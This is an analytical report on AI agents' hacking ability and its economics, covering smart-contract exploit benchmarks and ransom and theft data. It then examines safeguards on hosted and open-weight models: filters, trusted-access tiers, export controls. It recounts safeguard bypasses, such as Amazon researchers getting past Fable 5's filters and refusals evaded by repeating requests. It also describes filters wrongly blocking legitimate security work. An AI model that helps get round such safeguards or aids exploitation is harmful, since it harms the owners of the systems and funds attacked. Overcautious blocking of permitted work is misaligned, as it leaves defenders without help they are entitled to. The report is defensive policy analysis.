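In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which scores agents by how much they steal. The benchmark, from a project of the Anthropic Fellows program and MATS, a research training program, contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets a contract's code, a copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes to write an exploit. It starts with a million simulated units of the blockchain's currency, so a lack of capital never stops it. To pass, it must gain at least 0.1 units, which rules out tiny trading profits.

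With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. The models could have read about many of the real thefts in training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that thieves attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, for a maximum of $4.6 million.

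Over the previous year, simulated revenue on the later contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months, rising 920-fold from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The share of contracts that agents could exploit rose only 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, so most of the revenue growth came from exploiting contracts that held more money and taking more from each.

Two contracts made up 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $370,000 in total, an average of $22,000 each. On the richest contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus drained more of the funds that the same flaw exposed. Opus 4.5 took only $3.7 million from all the later contracts, so nearly all of its revenue seems to have come from that one. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a contract's complexity and the money it yielded, which depended instead on how much the contract held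 at the time. A model can therefore jump far up the trend line by breaking one more contract that holds a lot of money.

The trend has since become steeper. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 newer thefts. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. The paper puts the doubling time since Opus 4.5 at 0.7 months, compared with 1.1 months earlier (the original post gives 1.3). The $35 million isn't comparable with the earlier $4.6 million, because the contracts are different. This set of 12 also can't show much further progress, because a better model could only take more money from contracts that Mythos Preview has already exploited.

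### Breaking even

None of these sums is a profit, because they leave out what a real attacker would pay to search contracts that turn out to be sound. Every contract in the benchmark was already known to be vulnerable because thieves had exploited it. The same problem affects CyberChainBench, where the best of Huang and colleagues' agents made $57.4 million in simulated profit from 200 past cases, or about $287,000 per case, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

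Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each agent got one attempt per contract, and both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. For GPT-5, the cheaper of the two models, the accounts look like this:

| | Whole search | Per contract searched | Per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1.30 | $1,847 |
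| Cost of running the model | $3,476 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Difference | $218 | $0.08 | $109 |

The expected profit from searching one contract is

p × R − c,

where *p* is the chance of finding a flaw the agent can exploit, *R* is the average revenue from an exploit, and *c* is the cost of the search. With *R* at $1,847 and *c* at $1.22, the search breaks even if one contract in 1,514 yields an exploit. GPT-5 managed one in about 1,425.

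That margin is too thin to sustain a business. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500, and if the agent had found only that one, the search would have lost nearly $1,000. If flaws like these turn up at random, averaging two per 2,849 contracts, then 41% of searches this size would find one or none, and most of those would lose money. The costs also leave out wages, the work of building the agent, and the expense of turning stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money.

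The revenue depends on nobody else taking the money first, but in both cases somebody did. An anonymous white-hat hacker (one who breaks in to protect the owners) recovered and returned the money exposed by the $2,500 flaw while the researchers were arranging to rescue it. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

Still, an agent working alone found new flaws worth slightly more than the search cost, and Xiao and colleagues claimed no more than that. They call their costs a rough upper bound because they searched many contracts that a more selective attacker would have skipped. Timing also reduced the profit. In June, when the contract with the $2,500 flaw held more money, an attacker could have taken nearly $19,000 from it, and the same search would have made a profit of almost $17,000.

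### Cheaper attempts

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for two sets of mathematics problems, where the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.2-fold on the other. The rate for hacking could be inside or outside that range.

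Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70% across four generations of Claude models released within about six months. They conclude that the same budget buys about 3.4 times as many successes. That estimate is probably too high for a search like theirs, because most of the money went on runs that found nothing, and those runs don't necessarily get shorter when the successful ones do.

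If the whole search became 13 times cheaper, it would cost $267 and make a profit of about $3,400. Even with free computing, the profit couldn't exceed $3,694, the total amount the two flaws exposed. Cheaper computing has a larger effect on which searches are worth trying. At a thirteenth of the cost, an attacker would break even with one exploit in nearly 20,000 contracts, so it becomes worthwhile to search contracts that hold less money or are harder to break. But the price would fall for every attacker, and they would all be looking for the same flaws.

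### Other sources of money

Wei and colleagues also mention bug bounties and ransoms. A bounty is a legal payment, so it needs no laundering. The company decides whether to pay for a report and how much, and it usually pays only the first person to report a flaw. Bounties are a reasonable source of funds for a skilled researcher, but they are a weak reason to fear attackers, because anyone who collects one has helped get a flaw fixed.

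Ransoms bring in far more than the contract search did, though less than the billion dollars a year that Wei and colleagues cite. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Only 28.8% of victims paid, but the median payment rose to nearly $60,000. The security company Sophos (2026) found a payment rate of 48% in its own survey, but that figure covers only victims whose data the attackers had encrypted, who have more reason to pay than those whose data was only stolen.

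Coveware, a company that helps businesses respond to extortion, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the share of its clients who paid in the second quarter of 2026 was the lowest it had recorded. Among victims who had only lost data, 15% paid. Half of the clients who paid gave $150,000 or less, but a few very large payments raised the average to $1.88 million.

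Cryptocurrency thefts are even more uneven. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, but the total stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid put losses for the same period above $1 billion, while Quill Audits found $935.3 million in only 87 hacks. Immunefi's figures are identical to TRM's, so they may not be independent.

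Criminals known as initial access brokers can also break into a company's systems and sell the access to other criminals instead of using it themselves. According to The Record, the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and Chainalysis could trace only about $14 million in payments to brokers.

| Source of money | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms, Q2 2026 (Coveware) | $150,000 | $1.88 million |
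| Cryptocurrency thefts, first half of 2026 (TRM Labs) | $219,000 | $4.7 million |
| Access to one victim, 2026 (The Record) | – | $439 |
| New contract flaws in simulation, October 2025 (Xiao and colleagues) | – | $1,847 |

The ransom figures include only victims who paid, and the theft figures include only thefts that succeeded, so an attacker can't use either to estimate what the next attempt is likely to earn.

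A bigger problem for the argument is that the best-paid attacks mostly aren't the ones with automatic checks. The gang behind many of the largest ransoms in Coveware's figures phoned law firms posing as IT staff, and sometimes walked into their offices. In TRM's data, attacks on the keys, credentials and systems that control funds made up 15% of incidents and 76% of the losses. Contract exploits made up 125 of the 207 incidents but took a small share of the money. Losses were also concentrated in a few attacks in 2025, when three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the cryptocurrency stolen, according to Fortune (2025).

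An agent can practise exploiting a smart contract thousands of times on a copy, but it can't practise deceiving a particular finance director that way, and no program can reliably predict whether the lie would work. So hacking does pay, and attackers can check automatically whether it succeeded, but these are largely true of different kinds of attack.

Hacking could still pay enough to fund the improvement, because even a small share of the losses is a lot of money. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) attributes 44 of the quarter's 67 incidents to contract bugs. Those 44 incidents caused $87.7 million in losses, which is only 11% of the quarter's total but an average of about $2 million per incident.

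Hackers can also pay to improve an agent with money the agent didn't earn. The median ransom in Coveware's figures is more than 4,000 times Wei and colleagues' $36 budget, and more than 1,200 times the cost of training the small model. TRM attributes about $643 million of the thefts in the first half of 2026 to groups linked to North Korea, which is nearly 250 times what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model. Groups like these can afford to improve an agent long before it earns anything. Whether an agent can cover its own costs matters more for a newcomer with no other income.

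### Are agents behind real thefts?

The evidence that AI agents are committing the profitable thefts is thin. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* reported on two thefts in April that together took almost $600 million. According to TRM, the thieves appeared to have used AI to select targets and design exploits.

By August, TRM Labs was more cautious. Its *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) traces both thefts to social engineering (deceiving people) and finds no proof that AI wrote the exploit code behind the year's largest thefts. Hacken's account is closer to this than the May report is. Hacken blames one theft on a compromise of the people who approve transfers and the other on a bridge between blockchains that relied on a single validator, and concludes that an ordinary code audit would have caught neither problem.

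AI may have more to do with the growing number of small thefts. The number of hacks has more than doubled in a year, and TRM argues that language models make it easier to analyse contracts and adapt known exploits. But TRM also notes that there are more contracts to attack, and nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

AI was involved more directly in some individual cases. TRM recounts that Google's threat researchers found an attacker using an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that they believe the attacker developed the exploit with AI. Anthropic documented a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The demands don't show how much the victims paid.

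The case closest to a fully autonomous attack earned nothing, as far as anyone knows. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, an operation in which an agent broke into a system, stole credentials, spread to other machines and encrypted data. The victim had no reliable way to pay. Scholes (2026) adds in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that the attackers gave no bitcoin address and kept no decryption keys, so paying could not have recovered the data. Scholes also quotes a colleague who thought a human, apparently an unskilled one, was still directing the model.

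None of these cases shows a criminal spending stolen money on a better agent. But criminals have no reason to disclose what they spend, so it could be happening unreported.

### What eats into the profit

Most thieves have to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money before they can spend it. TRM found no use of AI in moving ransom payments between blockchains, probably because existing services already automate that work. The bottleneck comes later, at exchanges that check customers' identities and with the people who lend criminals their accounts. Criminals do use AI to forge identity documents for those checks, but an agent that gets better at exploiting software doesn't make the checks easier to pass.

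Large groups can pay others to launder their money. Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis figures of more than $82 billion in laundered cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. Laundering is therefore more of a cost than a barrier for anyone stealing millions. For someone with $218 of profit, any fee or delay could make the effort pointless.

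Police action against one gang can reduce the income of many other gangs. Law enforcement agencies that took down the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024 found that it had kept data victims had paid it to delete. Coveware links the record-low payment rate partly to victims' growing doubts about what they get for their money. Using an AI agent to break into more companies wouldn't ease those doubts.

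Competition probably matters most for agents that anyone can run. If ten attackers search the same contracts with similar models, they find many of the same flaws, and only one of them gets the money. Access brokers may already face something similar. The Record quotes Darkweb IQ, the firm that supplied the price data, describing an "oversupply" of access.

Quick patching protected neither of the two vulnerable contracts in the 2,849-contract test, and only the white-hat hacker saved any money. The developers of one contract never answered, and Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developers of the other. They describe this as a common problem on blockchains, where developers are often anonymous.

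### Profit as a score

All of this lowers what an attacker earns, but it doesn't necessarily slow the agent's learning, because real profits were already a poor score to learn from. GPT-5 succeeded on one contract in about 1,425. If an attacker changed the agent and wanted to test whether its success rate had doubled, they would need about 33,500 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards. At $1.22 a run, the comparison would cost about $82,000, more than 20 times what the whole search earned.

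Ransom payments would be a poor measure of how well an agent hacks. A negotiation can fail even when the break-in succeeded, and by the time a victim pays, the attacker may have changed the agent several times, which makes it hard to tell which version was responsible.

Simulated thefts from contracts with known flaws give much better feedback. The best agents succeed in about half of these simulations, and the result arrives within an hour. The amount taken can also show differences between agents that both succeed, as when Opus 4.5 took three times as much as GPT-5 from the same contract.

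Raw dollars are still a misleading score. If training gave credit in proportion to the money taken, two contracts would have received 92% of the credit for the 19 later thefts because they held the most money. An agent could improve on the other 17 and barely raise its total. Counting successes instead would treat a theft of $5,000 the same as one of $5 million, so the score would no longer measure income and would work much like a flag.

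## What can limits on access to hosted models and their fine-tuning achieve?

AI developers cannot prevent an attacker from rehearsing thefts on a private copy of a blockchain and counting the successes, because the attacker controls the practice target, the verifier and usually the scaffold. But the developer of a hosted model can decide who uses it, which requests it answers, how much anyone can use it, and whether customers can train it further.

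| Restriction | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Practice and real attacks | Work that resembles ordinary programming |
| Identity checks | Starting again after a ban | Misuse by people who pass the check |
| Records of use | Making many attempts unnoticed | A few scattered attempts |
| Limits on volume | Long or repeated attempts | Short, cheap attacks |
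| Closing a fine-tuning service | Training the model on its own successes | Changing the instructions or scaffold |

On the evidence so far, access to the model matters more than access to fine-tuning. Closing a fine-tuning service would not stop people from making extra attempts, which produced most of the gain in Wei and colleagues' $36 experiment, or from using new general models, which have tended to overtake older ones with special training.

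A hosted model is also "stateful" in Wei and colleagues' sense. Attackers can restore a copied program after every failure, but they can't erase the developer's record of their account. Each practice attack can add to that record, and the developer can close the account at any point. However, a defender testing their own software leaves much the same record.

### Filters

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and they add separate filters in case the training fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes filters called classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block what looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. When they block a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead.

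A filter that misses most harmful requests can still disrupt an agent, because an attack takes many steps. Suppose a filter catches one harmful request in ten, and an attack needs 30 of them. If the errors are independent, the attack has about a 4% chance of avoiding every block (0.9³⁰). Wrongful blocks also accumulate over the many steps of defenders' work. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests interrupts about a quarter of legitimate 30-step jobs.

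The filter often can't distinguish defensive requests from offensive ones by their wording alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who plans to fix the code or attack it. OpenAI responded by considering who was asking.

### Two schemes that have grown alike

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Its models refused fewer requests from people who had verified their identity, and selected organisations could get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added more tiers and set out a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tier included GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could analyse compiled programs without their source code. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for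 Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse fewer requests rather than to be more skilled. The scheme is now called Daybreak.

On 7 April, Anthropic gave a much smaller group of selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the initial group at about 40 organisations. CyberScoop reported roughly 50 initial partners, and about 150 more organisations when Anthropic expanded the group in June.

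Anthropic then released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with much stronger safeguards, to the public on 9 June. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers of reduced safeguards, all of which include Mythos models. In about six months, Anthropic went from giving access to a chosen list of companies to accepting applications, including from independent researchers on a paid plan.

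By December, the two companies' tiers looked like this:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals in defensive work, on models up to GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
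| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Customers without approval can still use GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards if their plan includes it, although OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for hacking. So both companies now sell their strongest general model widely and restrict what it will do. OpenAI withholds only its specialised models from customers without approval. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval on top of Daybreak Red.

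When it launched, OpenAI's lower access tier, Blue, allowed little of the most dangerous work. According to OpenAI, Blue raised the share of sensitive requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the same requests, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, available through Red, completed 57.3%. An impostor who got into Blue would therefore have gained much less than one who got into Red, at least on requests like these.

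For access, OpenAI's current rules require individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber also works only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their registration details. For the Red Team tier, it also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and proof that the applicant does red-team work.

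Neither programme's published rules cap the number of attempts at a target. Anthropic limits the number of approved users, but one user can run an agent thousands of times. Wei and colleagues gained a lot from repeated attempts, so without such a cap, the programmes rely heavily on monitoring.

### Use that the developer cannot see

Developers need records to monitor how their models are used, but some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on this "zero data retention". It was also concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about who is using the model and why.

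Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, but an organisation can arrange it separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention, an organisation must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic normally keeps Mythos data for 30 days, though some customers can keep their existing exemptions. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the automated checks on data in the customer's own storage.

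A filter can judge each request as it arrives without storing anything, but detecting that an account has attacked 300 different programs in a week requires a record of its past requests. The exemptions therefore weaken the most important safeguard against repeated attacks, although only for organisations the companies have approved.

Both companies also forbid approved users from sharing their access, so a security firm's customers can benefit from its work but generally can't prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch. This limit breaks the attacker's loop, because someone who receives only a finished patch can't direct the next attempt. The limit protects less well when the output is a list of unrepaired flaws,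 since finding where to attack is often a large part of the work.

### Who can still fine-tune a hosted model?

OpenAI is phasing out hosted fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. Since 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model for 60 days have also been unable to create new training jobs. The remaining customers can create them until 6 January 2027, and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI gives no reason, so the change may be unrelated to security.

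The models customers could fine-tune were old in any case. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote in May that customers could train only versions of GPT-4.1 on worked examples, and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October. If the user was right, by December the remaining customers could train nothing newer than GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

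Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft extended access to fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for customers who were already using it by the end of March. Tessl, a software company, wrote in May that businesses could fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's, but didn't specify which versions. This evidence doesn't show that an outside customer can train a current frontier model.

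The developers also disclose little in their terms about how they screen fine-tuning. Error messages that OpenAI customers posted in March mention a moderation test for refusals, so OpenAI apparently checked whether a tuned model still refused harmful requests. Such a check would be sensible, because Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with little loss of ability. Their result suggests that fine-tuning may threaten a hosted model's safeguards more than it improves the model's skill. A developer that hosts a tuned model can still put separate filters around it.

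Closing hosted fine-tuning services would probably do little to hinder attackers, since Normann and colleagues got their large gain without using one. The developers also train their own models for security work and sell access to them, so an approved customer can get a specialised hacking model without training anything.

### The American government steps in

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) reports that it also provides for classified benchmark tests. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the order states it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing,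 preclearance, or permitting".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

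Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic also says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the government cut off all users' access to two models because of something other available models could also do.

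Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published nothing to counter it. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that officials relied on verbal evidence and reported no expert-led evaluation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

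The restrictions were lifted in stages. On 26 June, the department let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI confirmed the same day that, under government pressure, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. It said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

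In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test both.

Critics on both the left and right concluded that the voluntary system isn't voluntary. The Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Just Security had argued that the government couldn't lawfully impose preclearance without statutory authority. The June letter achieved much of the same effect through export controls. It seems fair to call that licensing if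 the threat of another letter shapes every release.

Early access could still be useful. Thirty days is long enough to test a model with large budgets, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through even AISI's hardest network in less than a day. But the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether officials use the time to test modified agents, or what result would delay a release.

### How much time does restriction buy?

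Anthropic defends its restricted release of Mythos mainly as a head start for defenders, who could find and repair flaws before models with similar abilities became generally available or reached attackers. The verifier argument supports this, because attackers can begin improving a capable model as soon as they have it, so delaying their access also delays those improvements.

The head start on other hosted models was short. About two weeks after Mythos Preview's limited release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did as well on AISI's company network as the first version of Mythos Preview tested there. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 faced safeguards, but a company that restricts its own model can't control when a competitor releases a similar one, or control models that people download.

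### Who bears the cost?

Defenders also need many of the abilities that the filters block. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being refused after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a common programming tool. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged that the filters might divert some legitimate security work from Fable 5.

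Such complaints are almost inevitable if malicious requests are rare. Suppose one security request in a thousand is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones, so about ten in eleven blocked requests had a legitimate purpose. Identity checks help because they let the developer relax the filter for people who are less likely to be attackers.

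The checks are harder on small defenders. Independent researchers can't apply for the highest tiers at either company. To join Anthropic's Red Team tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

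The companies have tried to reduce this burden. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which security firms use the restricted models for their customers, who then need no approval of their own. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a separate fund for state and local governments. The partner programmes address the objection better than the credits do, because the local-government credits pay for publicly available models and don't by themselves help with work that those models refuse.

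A second objection is that private companies now decide who gets the best tools for defence. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but OpenAI also chooses who gets access. Although it promises objective criteria, its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it.

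Anthropic has published more of its grounds for rejecting organisations. It considers where an organisation operates, whether somebody could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but Anthropic applies them at its own discretion. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and neither company describes an independent appeal. Government involvement doesn't clearly solve this, because Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government, so a foreign electricity company may need the approval of both.

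The third problem is stolen identities. TRM Labs found that criminals already use AI to forge the documents that cryptocurrency exchanges ask for, and even a genuine document doesn't show what its holder intends. Criminals could also take over an approved defender's account, which the companies have put much of their effort into preventing. A physical security key helps protect an account if its password is stolen. Anthropic also limits access keys, the codes that let software use an account, to seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December, even its lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys.

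These measures make impersonation harder, but nobody has published how often it succeeds. OpenAI recently removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue, citing a technical issue in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. It apologised but didn't say what had gone wrong or whether anyone had been wrongly admitted.

### Has misuse fallen?

No published evidence shows that either scheme has reduced misuse. OpenAI's 95% figure measures how often a model answers sensitive requests, and Anthropic's 99% figure measures how well a filter blocks one known technique in a test. Defenders used their access to Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, but this does not show that the limits kept attackers from using it.

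Measuring a reduction in misuse would be difficult even with the companies' full cooperation. An attacker who gives up after a refusal looks the same in the records as one who moves to another model. Better monitoring also uncovers more cases, so reported misuse can rise while actual misuse falls. The companies could at least publish how many approved accounts they have closed for abuse, how long the abuse lasted before they noticed, and how the closure rate compares with that of ordinary accounts. An outside auditor could also compare attacks before and after a change in access, but the result would be hard to interpret because all models are improving rapidly.

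The best evidence for monitoring predates both schemes. Anthropic was able to document how a criminal used Claude Code for extortion because the model ran on its own machines, but by then the criminal had already targeted many organisations.

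## What can be done about models anyone can download?

A developer that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters) can't refuse a request, notice 300 attempts on the same program, or stop anyone from training the model further.

A developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Users can also leave out any filters the developer publishes with the weights.

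The argument about automatic success checks applies most strongly to open-weight models. With a downloaded model and a copy of the target, an attacker can make thousands of failed attempts without anyone else knowing. Refusals are a small obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusals.

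Attempts are also cheap. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The lower price doesn't make up for every difference in skill. On AISI's company network, DeepSeek got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model released seven months earlier.

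### How far behind are they?

The most capable hacking models are still hosted, which gives defenders time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in June, did as well on 70 short tasks as hosted models from February. On the company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

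The American evaluators at CAISI (2026) agreed, finding that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, while its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the network's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of the attacker's choosing, which the best models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. But it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts at the network. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can start again after each failure has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 90% chance within 22.

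GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

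Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap hasn't necessarily widened since July, because AISI counted the months between release dates, while Epoch may have counted back from the time of writing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* two months after GLM-5.3 appeared, describe Epoch's result as a comparison with hosted models from "6-7 months ago".

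GLM-5.3 also suggests that further training can greatly improve a model's hacking ability. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all its gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In principle, anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could have trained it further too, though few could have matched Z.ai's resources.

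If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind hosted models, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against such forecasts because open-weight developers may not be able to repeat the large jumps that hosted models made from April 2026 onwards.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Developers often defend releasing a model by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the danger from existing models and tools. Absolute risk, by contrast, is all the harm that people could do with the model, whatever else is available. The marginal standard is appealing because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download one that is just as dangerous.

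Judging each release only by how much danger it adds to what is already available works badly for a series of releases. Suppose experts agree that an open-weight model becomes too dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of realistic attacks, and the best one available completes 30%. Five developers then release models in turn, each four percentage points better than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little danger, but the fifth model reaches 50%. If the fifth developer had checked its model's total score against the 50% limit, it would not have released the model.

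Wallace and colleagues raised this concern about OpenAI's own method. They judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warned that a series of releases could gradually reach the High or Critical level without a large jump in any one of them. Open-weight models can improve quickly. On ExploitBench, the best open-weight score rose from 24% with GLM-5.2 to 32% with Kimi K3, whose weights were due about six weeks after GLM-5.2's.

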